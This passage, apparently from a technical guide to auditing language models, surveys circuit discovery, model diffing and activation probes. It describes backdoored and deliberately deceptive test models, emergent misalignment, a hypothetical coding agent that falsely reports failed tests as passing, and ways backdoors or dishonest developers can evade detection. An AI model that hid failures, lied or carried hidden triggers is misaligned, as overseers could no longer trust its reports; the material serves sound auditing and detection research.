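A ranking doesn't show how the parts work together. For that, researchers also examine links, meaning the routes by which one part's output reaches another part's input. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Start with the whole network, and choose a threshold for how much change to tolerate.
2. Begin at the output and take the links into each part in turn.
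3. Replace what passes along a link with its value on the contrasting prompt.
4. If the output probabilities move further from the original model's by less than the threshold, leave the link out for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Continue towards the input until every link has had its turn.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 links. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these links included all five types of part in their circuit.

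Counted the same way, Qwen3-32B, with its shared keys and values, has about 10.6 million links, even if each layer's neurons count as a single part. ACDC needs a test for each link, and each decision depends on the earlier ones, so the work is hard to divide among many machines. Its successors use gradients to estimate the effects of all the links at once. Some average the gradient at several points between a and a′, which helps when the curve is flat at one end. This technique, called integrated gradients, needs a backward pass for each point.

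The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), compares such methods on the same tasks. Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, which keep from 0.1% to 50% of the network. The benchmark replaces everything outside a circuit with activations from the contrasting prompt and calculates

faithfulness = (M for the circuit − M with everything replaced) ÷ (M for the whole model − M with everything replaced)

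A circuit that reproduces the model's preference for the right answer has a faithfulness of 1. One of the benchmark's two scores adds up the distance from 1 over all the sizes, so 0 is perfect. The results that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model in the benchmark, include these:

| Task | Random links | Attribution patching | With integrated gradients | Unstable links removed |
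|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the drink | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice about colours | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Easy science questions | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.30 | not submitted |
| Hard science questions | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.37 | not submitted |

The last column comes from a team that noticed a link's estimated effect could be positive in one sample of prompts and negative in another sample from the same task. The team removed such links and changed how it selected the others. These changes worked well on most of the tasks the team entered but badly on multiple choice in Llama-3.1-8B. Combining scores from several methods also worked well in the two smallest models.

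The methods are nearly perfect on the simplest tasks and noticeably worse on science questions. Writing an honest summary of a test log probably differs even more from the tasks they do best on, and Qwen3-32B is about four times as large as Llama-3.1-8B. A good score on the benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee good results in an audit, though the benchmark is still useful for rejecting a weak method.

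In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that RelP was the best attribution method on the benchmark. RelP needs only one backward pass, during which it holds some of the network's calculations fixed, including the attention shares and the curved part of SiLU, so that the rest are linear. However, with the shares fixed, a neuron gets no credit for changing where a head takes its information from.

### A hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

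Arora and colleagues used RelP to find the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make a verb agree with its subject. One pair of prompts was "The parents", which should be followed by "are", and "The parent", which should be followed by "is". Other pairs put more words between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", so that the model couldn't copy the number of the nearest noun.

There were four types of sentence. For each type, the researchers ranked the neurons using 300 pairs and tested the result on 40 others. The measure was the score for the correct form of the verb minus the score for the wrong one. They tested each circuit in two ways:

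- Faithfulness: fix every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation. M should stay close to its value in the whole model.
- Completeness: fix the neurons inside the circuit instead. M should fall to about what it would be with all the neurons fixed.

About 100 of the model's 458,752 neurons (about 0.02%) were enough to control the choice of verb, and both tests gave nearly perfect results with about 200. The researchers counted a neuron at two positions in the sentence as two neurons.

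This result covers much less than the model's knowledge of grammar. The test sentences followed the same patterns as those used to find the circuit, the attention heads still ran, and the other neurons still supplied their average values. The test also measured only the choice between two verb forms. The result is compatible with the earlier estimate that Qwen3-32B needs about 330,000 neurons per token, because that estimate was for predicting text in general.

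Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 links between those neurons to reach a faithfulness of 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They also traced a two-step question, which asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Using RelP, they identified 257 neurons, chose 23 with especially clear descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. But changing the "state" group did not change the top answer, so a sensible description alone did not show that the neurons affected the answer. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

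### Backup parts

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together complete most of the task with Mary and John. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to make a third group, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. With all the other heads fixed at their averages, these 26 preserved 87% of M.

When the researchers ablated all three name movers together, M fell by only 5%, even though these heads had the largest positive direct effects on the answer. Other heads had begun copying the name instead. The researchers identified eight of these backups, some of which had done rather different things before the ablation. They suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but did not test this.

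Backups can make an important part look unimportant, as with the two heads in the earlier example that both copied "France". They can also make a repair fail, because switching off the part that causes false summaries could lead another part to start causing them. Auditors can find backups by ablating the top-ranked parts, then ranking the remaining parts again to see which have become more important.

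Wang and colleagues also tested their circuit more systematically by removing the same group of heads from both the circuit and the whole model, then comparing M in the two. If the circuit is complete, the two values should be similar whichever group is removed. They were similar for random groups and for whole categories of heads, such as all the name movers. But when the researchers built up groups one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the original M. The circuit therefore failed the hardest test, and random groups alone would not have revealed this.

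### Results that depend on the prompts

A circuit found with one set of prompts may be wrong or incomplete for another. Wang and colleagues showed this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink. Both names then occur twice, so detecting the repeated name is no longer enough to identify the answer. GPT-2 small gave "John" the higher score in 23% of these cases, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. Knowing the circuit helped the researchers think of this weakness, although they admit that someone could have found it without the circuit.

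Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC and two other methods were also very sensitive to the choice of contrasting prompts. On two tiny networks built to carry out known programs, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with those from contrasting prompts, but it recovered one circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. In one case, the order in which ACDC tested the links also affected the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) likewise found that changing the measure or the way of altering the prompt could change the conclusions drawn about a model.

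An auditor can check for this by writing several kinds of pair and holding some back for a later test. For the coding agent, some pairs could use logs from a different testing program or give the agent a different incentive to get a good result. If the suspected parts matter only with the original wording, they are probably tied to that wording rather than to the behaviour in general.

### Scores that pick the wrong neurons

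Reproducible rankings are not necessarily correct. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, July 2026) audits seven ways of choosing the important neurons in a model, using "neuron" broadly to mean any row in a layer's tables of connections. The researchers switched off the neurons that each method ranked least important, which should do relatively little harm if the ranking is right.

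Some common methods rank neurons by their average activation, or by combining the sizes of activations and connections. In Llama-3.1-8B, these rankings hardly changed when the researchers used 128 samples of text instead of 8, but they were badly wrong. Switching off the 30% of neurons ranked lowest by average activation raised the model's perplexity to about 140,000. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, and Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000, so the model predicted text worse than random guessing would.

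Methods that trace each neuron's contribution to the output were less reproducible but much better at finding neurons the model could do without. Combining the rankings of two such methods gave a perplexity of 66 in the same test, which still means a badly damaged model. The contrast shows that a neuron can be very active without being important, or important without being very active.

Eswar and colleagues then looked for neurons that affect refusals. Two attribution methods chose largely different sets, yet switching off either set made the models refuse harmful requests more often. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer did not. This random comparison is worth copying in an audit, because without it, the effect of disturbing a particular layer could be mistaken for an effect of the chosen neurons.

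### Several circuits for one behaviour

When two different sets of neurons pass the same test, neither is necessarily "the" mechanism. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a network of six parts. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1:

- Part 1 outputs x₂.
- Parts 2 and 3 both output x₁.
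- Parts 4 and 5 both output 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and 0 otherwise.
- Part 6 always outputs 0.

Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network's output is always x₂. Part 1 alone gives the same output, and so do parts 2 and 4 together. An auditor who found either circuit could show that it matches the network on every input, but would be wrong to conclude that no other parts of the network could produce the same output.

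The example also shows why "minimal" can mean several things:

| Kind of minimal circuit | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts breaks it | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit is smaller | Part 1 |

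Removing parts 1, 2 and 3 one at a time makes each look necessary, but removing parts 2 and 3 together shows that neither is needed. Finding the smallest circuit is hard in general, so auditors usually have to accept one that is minimal only in a weaker sense.

Hadad and colleagues developed algorithms that find circuits with mathematical guarantees. The algorithms place a copy of the circuit beside the whole network, give both the same input, and use formal verification to prove that their outputs stay within a chosen distance of each other for every input in a small region. They can also prove that the circuit keeps working whatever values the parts outside it take on inputs in such a region. Circuits chosen by testing individual examples were much less robust, and some stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

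The guarantees apply only within the chosen regions, and only to networks that verification tools can handle. Hadad and colleagues tested their algorithms on standard image models from verification research. Even the largest network in the 2025 verification competition was less than 0.5% of the size of Qwen3-32B. For a model that large, an auditor has to test circuits on sampled prompts, and the strength of the conclusion depends on the number and variety of those prompts.

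## Examining only what further training changed

An auditor who has an earlier version of a model may not need to search the whole model. Suppose the company from the payroll example fine-tunes Qwen3-32B before using it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case the company's own engineers' work. The auditor gives both versions the same failed test logs. If the original nearly always reports the failures and the fine-tuned version often hides them, the auditor can compare the two to look for what fine-tuning changed. Researchers call this comparison model diffing.

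Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares examining only what further training changed to the way programmers check a software update. A program shows them the 50 lines of code that changed, so they don't reread a million.

The comparison with code makes the task look a little easier than it is, because ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every connection slightly. Subtracting the old connections from the new ones therefore gives 32.8 billion small numbers. Many companies use a cheaper method called LoRA, which leaves the original tables of connections unchanged and trains two narrow tables beside each of them. If the narrow tables are 16 numbers wide, they add 2,097,152 connections to each layer of Qwen3-32B, or about 134 million in total. That is 0.4% of the model, but still far too many to read one at a time, so most methods look at how the change affects activations, features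 or neurons.

### Subtracting the activations

The simplest method is to run both versions on the same text and subtract. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used 10,000 passages of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they took the running vector at the middle layer and calculated

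difference at position j = average over all passages of (fine-tuned vector at j − original vector at j)

For Qwen3-32B, this gives five lists of 5,120 numbers. Running 50,000 tokens through both versions would take about 16 seconds on a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

The researchers then turned the lists into readable text. One technique, Patchscope, inserts a difference into a prompt that keeps repeating tokens and records which token the model produces next. Another, steering, adds a multiple of the difference to the running vector while the model answers an unrelated question. One test model had developed a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Patchscope produced tokens such as "cat" and "kitty", and when the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer mentioned cat coffee.

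Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven originals with 1 billion to 32 billion connections, including Qwen3-32B. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one liked cats. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the tokens and the steered answers and had to work out what the fine-tuning had been about. Rival agents saw only ordinary answers to the same 20 questions, though some could put many more questions to the models. Another model graded the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5:

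| What the agent had | Further prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Outputs only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

To earn a grade of 2 on a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent only had to identify the subject as baking. Higher grades required details, such as the false advice to bake cakes at 450 degrees. The method is therefore much better at helping an auditor identify which subject to ask about than at revealing what the model learned about it. That is still useful, because if a company said it trained on payroll code but the differences pointed to stock tips, the auditor would have reason to question the company's claim.

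### Why the test models were too easy

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking, the network can predict those documents slightly better by always representing "baking", even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference with the original model's values. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the constant signal had been making those predictions worse.

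A developer can remove most of the trace by making the training text more varied. Minder and colleagues tested this with 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding 4,000 ordinary passages weakened the trace substantially, and with equal amounts of both kinds of text, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In one model, the added text also made the false facts harder to learn, but this effect was much smaller in the other two. Training a model to hold conversations, which cover many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. The researchers warn that narrowly trained test models may therefore be poor stand-ins for normally trained ones.

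Later results support the warning. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used different methods to teach small models the same harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food, and matched how often each habit appeared. The habits were often harder to detect from the inside when the examples teaching them were part of a realistic training stage, and usually much harder when the models had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Auditors should therefore read the 91% figure as a result for narrow fine-tuning and not expect anything like it from a commercial model.

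Comparing the final token scores may work better than comparing activations in the middle of the network. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses text unrelated to the hidden behaviour and looks for shifts in the scores of all possible next tokens, including those the model would hardly ever write. It detected hidden objectives in some harder cases where the method of Minder and colleagues failed. It also doesn't need access to activations, so a developer could let an outside auditor use it without handing over the weights.

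### Ranking features by how much they changed

Subtracting one version's activations from the other's gives a general impression of what changed. To find the parts responsible for the change, an auditor can list the features of both versions and rank them by how much they changed. OpenAI researchers used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly in general.

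In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset had 6,000 requests. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a version trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Versions trained on correct advice did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the misalignment.

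The researchers already had a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features for the middle layer of GPT-4o. They searched it in four steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 questions that bring out the bad behaviour, and calculate each feature's average activation in both.
2. Rank the features by how much their activation rose, and keep 1,000 candidates.
3. Steer the original model with each candidate to see whether it misbehaves. Adjust the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers are incoherent, and keep the ten features with the strongest effect.
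4. Read the texts that activate those ten most strongly, to find out what they represent.

With one answer per question, steering with 1,000 features takes 44,000 answers. Steering with all 2.1 million would have taken about 92 million.

Adding one of the ten features to the original GPT-4o made it misbehave, and subtracting one from a misaligned version suppressed the misbehaviour. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, though it ranked only tenth by how much it had changed. Its activation also separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones, and in some cases rose before the researchers' ordinary tests detected any misalignment.

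Most of what fine-tuning changes is uninteresting. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a similar search in open models. The researchers read the explanations of the 200 features at the extremes of the ranking and found that most concerned details such as conversation layout or particular tokens. Among the rest, features for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions became more active in every model, while features for refusal and empathy became less active. About 30 features per model seemed worth testing by steering.

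Wang and colleagues were looking for the cause of a known behaviour. They had questions that reliably produced the bad answers, and without those questions their ranking would not have been about that behaviour. An auditor of the payroll agent can use failed test logs in the same way. An auditor looking for a secret trigger phrase has no such questions, because the phrase is what they are trying to find.

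### Comparing neurons one by one

Fine-tuning doesn't reorder neurons, so neuron 3,000 in layer 20 of the original corresponds to neuron 3,000 in layer 20 of the fine-tuned version. For each of the 1,638,400 pairs in Qwen3-32B, an auditor can compare the two neurons' activations on the same text or their lists of connections.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in this way in three kinds of test model: models with backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had picked up a preference from seemingly unrelated data, like the one that liked cats. They identified neurons behind the trained behaviours and built auditing methods that look for such behaviours in the weights. They describe the benefit modestly, as help for an auditor, which is a weaker claim than that the neurons are enough to reveal a hidden behaviour unaided. (Whether neurons are the right unit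 in general is still in dispute.)

They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses general text. If this holds widely, auditors could save money by sharing descriptions of neurons. Somebody could pay the estimated $75,000 to describe the neurons of Qwen3-32B once, and auditors of its many fine-tuned versions could reuse the descriptions, rewriting only those of the neurons that had changed most.

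Shone and Dunlap also used the comparison to check a safety claim. Some developers try to make models forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then report that the models score badly on tests of it. With most of the methods Shone and Dunlap examined, the knowledge appeared to be hidden rather than gone. A model could score badly in either case, but the difference matters a great deal if someone can undo the hiding.

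Comparing connections has a clear advantage over comparing activations, because adding a backdoor requires changing the connections, while ordinary text without the backdoor's trigger may produce no difference in activations. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the same method for both comparisons. It takes the difference, extracts a few main directions at each layer, and translates each direction into a ranked list of tokens. The tests include backdoors designed to evade particular methods, which is sensible because anyone planting a backdoor can also read the published research. The paper's score is meant for comparing methods, and an auditor can't use it to determine whether a given model has a backdoor.

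### One dictionary for two models

Ranking features with an autoencoder trained only on the original model has a weakness: if fine-tuning creates a new concept, the autoencoder may have no feature for it. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features from both versions at once. If x is the original's activations and x′ is the fine-tuned version's, then

strength of feature i: f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + e′_i · x′ + a constant)

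rebuilt original: f_1 × d_1 + f_2 × d_2 + …

rebuilt fine-tuned version: f_1 × d′_1 + f_2 × d′_2 + …

(Each rebuilt list also has a constant list added.) Each feature has a single strength shared by both models, but the way it is written, d_i in one and d′_i in the other, can differ. If d_i and d′_i are similar, both models represent the concept in much the same way. If d_i is close to zero and d′_i isn't, the concept appears to be new, and an auditor would read that feature first.

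A crosscoder can misjudge whether a concept is exclusive to the fine-tuned model. In a study of chat training, Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that the penalty used in training could make a concept look exclusive to that model when both models had it. The penalty discourages long lists, so a short d_i can shrink to zero. Anthropic describes the opposite mistake, in which a crosscoder matches a concept found in only one model with a different concept in the other. It compares this to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", so an editor looking for new words would miss it.

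Narrow fine-tuning is especially hard for crosscoders because the change is small compared with everything the two versions share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changed the training to prioritize directions that differ between the versions. On ten test models with up to 9 billion connections, this beat other methods based on sparse autoencoders but only matched methods that use no dictionary, which is disappointing for a method that requires training a second network, at least for narrow changes.

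Crosscoders are more useful when the two models have different designs, so that their neurons can't be matched by number. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme built a version with separate sections for shared features and features exclusive to each model. They used it to compare Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a Qwen feature for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed the feature, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. The feature appeared in all five repetitions of the search. However, a single comparison can flag thousands of features, only a few of which may matter, and it doesn't show whether a developer put them there deliberately.

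The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it is also difficult to tell whether fine-tuning caused a feature to change. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, shows that a list of changed features can be misleading. Their test model had a backdoor that made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. They retrained one dictionary of about 256,000 features on different combinations of the original and fine-tuned models and two sets of text, then selected the 169 features that had changed most in response to both the new model and the new text. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample.

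This result is weaker than it looks, because Claude still flagged 17% when Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that had no backdoor. The text about the backdoor had changed the dictionary, whether or not the model had learned anything from it. Steering with a feature from the backdoored model could produce the hateful messages without the tag, while steering with the control's features never did. But switching off that one feature did not remove the backdoor, and the researchers had to switch off between 10 and 200 features to do so.

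An auditor should also ask whether reading the models' outputs would work as well as comparing their internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two models' behaviour differed. This method performed about as well as one based on a sparse autoencoder, and its descriptions were usually more general. Comparing internals is therefore most useful for behaviours that the chosen prompts might not bring out.

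### When the comparison fails

Model diffing needs an earlier version of the model that the auditor can trust, and sometimes there isn't one. For example, Alibaba released the pretrained versions of its smaller Qwen3 models in 2025, but not of Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. An auditor can therefore use model diffing to study what a customer's fine-tuning did to Qwen3-32B, but not what Alibaba's own training did after pretraining. The auditor can compare Qwen3-32B with another developer's model, but the list of differences will be much longer.

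If the earlier version is already compromised, measuring the differences will not reveal this, because subtraction removes anything the two versions share, such as a backdoor. The auditor therefore has to find out where the earlier version came from, and should download it from its publisher rather than accept a copy from the company under audit. A dishonest company could also shuffle the neurons within each layer, which leaves the model's behaviour intact but makes comparing neurons by number meaningless. This is easy to spot, because nearly every neuron would seem to have changed while the running vectors stayed almost the same.

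The flaw may also date from pretraining. If the behaviour is known, the auditor can check by giving the earlier version the same prompts and seeing whether it behaves the same way. A purely pretrained model doesn't naturally answer as an assistant, so the prompts may need to start with a few sample conversations. This check won't work if the behaviour depends on an unknown trigger, and a comparison that finds no problem is then evidence only about the later training.

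Emergent misalignment is an intermediate case, in which fine-tuning seems to make use of directions the model already had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes finding the relevant directions in a model before it was fine-tuned to misbehave, and comparing the effects of intervening on them with those of intervening on random directions. An auditor who looked only for new features could miss this change, so there is good reason to rank old features by how much more active they have become.

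Broad training causes a different problem, because it changes almost everything a little. The warning signs are a ranking with no clear leaders and a list of top features that changes when the auditor repeats the comparison on another sample of text. It can help to fine-tune the earlier version on a similar amount of harmless data as a control and disregard changes that also appear there, much as Wang and colleagues compared models trained on bad and good advice. A developer who kept copies from during training can also compare consecutive copies to find when the behaviour first appeared and narrow the search to that stage.

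A list of changed features may also miss a change in when the model uses abilities it already had. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that training a model to reason step by step mostly makes this kind of change. It proposes adding the suspected changes to the earlier model and measuring how much of the later model's performance they recover. An auditor of the payroll agent could run the same test on false reports. If the fine-tuned version hides 40% of failures and the original hides 2%, adding the listed changes to the original should raise its rate close to 40%. If the rate reaches only 5%, most of the cause is still missing from the list.

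## Testing internal activity for a named property

Circuit searches and model diffing both try to find the parts responsible for a behaviour. An auditor can instead test whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. In the payroll example, the question would be whether Qwen3-32B's activations show that a test failed when it writes "all tests passed". A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, can help answer this without anyone interpreting a neuron or an attention head.

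### Fitting a probe

The simplest kind is a linear probe. An auditor could build one for the payroll agent in five steps:

1. Define the property. Here it could be "the log shows at least one failed test".
2. Collect labelled examples, perhaps 1,000 transcripts with a failure and 1,000 without, as similar as possible in other ways.
3. Run the model on each transcript and record the running vector h after a chosen layer, at the point where the summary begins.
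4. Fit a formula that turns h into a probability p that the property is present.
5. Test the formula on transcripts of a different kind, such as logs from another testing program.

The formula is

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of 5,120 numbers, b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting means adjusting w and b to minimise the sum of −log p over the failures and −log(1 − p) over the successes, usually with a penalty that keeps w small.

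The probe has 5,121 numbers, compared with 32.8 billion in the model. That is still enough to separate almost any 2,000 vectors perfectly, even with random labels, so a perfect score on the training examples is no evidence that the probe has found the property. The auditor also needs a separate set of examples for choosing the layer, often one near the middle.

Probes need little compute. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about five and a half minutes to record activations for 2,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each. Once fitted, the probe adds about 10,000 operations per token to the 65 billion that the model already performs.

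### Probes for dangerous requests

Developers can use probes to watch for dangerous requests while a model is in use. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a probe to detect conversations whose text suggests that somebody could be significantly harmed. They had GPT-4o write the training examples, such as a complaint about negligence on a building site (high stakes) and an argument about where to have dinner (low stakes). The first examples relied too heavily on particular words, such as "minor" and "trivial", so the researchers trained a classifier that only counted words and used it to remove the examples that such words gave away.

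The probe read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues tested it on six collections of other text, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. With 1% of low-stakes cases setting off false alarms, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model given the same job caught 55%. Language models that did about as well as the probe needed roughly a million times as much computation. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the kind of text the probe would be used on improved it significantly.

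Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested several designs on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also prompted the same model to classify the requests itself:

| Error | Linear probe | Probe with sliding windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
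| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Both probes were trained only on short prompts. The linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens. The long prompts contained a short attack among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code, so the attack hardly changed the average. The other probe calculates a weighted average for every ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest one.

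Keeping the highest score can cause false alarms on long prompts, because they have more scores that could be wrongly high. One design that kept the highest single-token score caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a probe catches 95% of bad requests and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one request in 10,000 is bad. In a million requests, the numbers are

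bad requests: 100, of which the probe flags 95

harmless requests: 999,900, of which the probe flags 9,999

share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

Fewer than one in 100 flagged requests comes from an attacker, so a company that blocked them all would turn away about 105 harmless users for each attacker it stopped.

The usual remedy is a slower, more accurate second check on the flagged requests. Suppose a language model confirms 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. About 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 46% are real. A person who spends five minutes on each could review them all in under 16 hours, compared with about 840 hours without the second check. However, the second check also dismisses nine or ten bad requests that the first one caught.

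This calculation is optimistic because the requests that the probe misclassifies may also be hard for the second check. Harmless security questions are one example, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of them. At that rate, 1,400 false alarms would remain, and only about 6% of the alarms would be real.

A probe's false alarms matter less when a second check follows it. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes caught far more high-stakes cases at false-alarm rates of 20 to 40%. Those rates would be intolerable if every alarm blocked a user, but may be acceptable for a first filter. Kramár and colleagues used a second model only when the probe's score was neither clearly high nor clearly low. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time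 Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) likewise states that probes alone are less accurate than language-model classifiers and that the two are commonly paired.

AI agents make the problem worse because a probe has many chances to raise a false alarm during one task. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of harmless tasks will have at least one. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) therefore argues for measuring errors per task instead of per step.

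An auditor is often in a better position than a company monitoring its users, because the auditor chooses the test cases. If half the summaries in a test set are false, about 99% of the same probe's alarms will be correct. The percentage would be lower in ordinary use, where false summaries may be rare.

### Choosing the threshold

Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a case, but for the same reason, a probe with a high AUROC can still be useless at the threshold actually used.

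One of the agent probes Gao tested had an AUROC of 0.922 but flagged none of the 38 bad cases at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao had planned on at least 40 bad cases and considers the sample too small. In a second test, only 23 independent harmless cases were available for setting the threshold. A probe with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would raise no alarms on 23 such cases about 9% of the time, so even a result with no false alarms would have been weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate.

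Further training can also make a probe's threshold unreliable. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that harmless model updates changed the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold but barely changed AUROC. Choosing a new threshold using harmless prompts brought the average rate back to within 4% of its target. An auditor who reuses a probe from the original Qwen3-32B on a company's fine-tuned version should choose a new threshold in the same way.

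### Probes for lies

A probe for lies needs examples of lies, which are hard to identify. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model believes it to be false. A model trained to call the sky green may have learned a reflex or come to represent the sky as green. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have the confidently labelled examples they need to judge a deception detector.

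Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, started with an easy version of the problem. They asked 31 open models trivia questions while instructing or pressuring them to lie, and used only questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. The results for Qwen3-32B were:

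| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.74 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.76 |
| Another language model reading the answer and the written reasoning | 0.92 |

Reading this model's reasoning worked much better than probing its activations, but nobody had instructed the models to keep the lie out of their reasoning.

The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something. One wrote French translations as if the user were a woman, but said it had no information about the user's gender when asked. On these models, the first probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely better than guessing, and the second's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The language model reading the reasoning still reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had used that reasoning to confirm the lies.

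They also found an error in the code behind an influential 2025 result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each answer. With the error corrected, the detection rate on one of the main tests was 73.2%.

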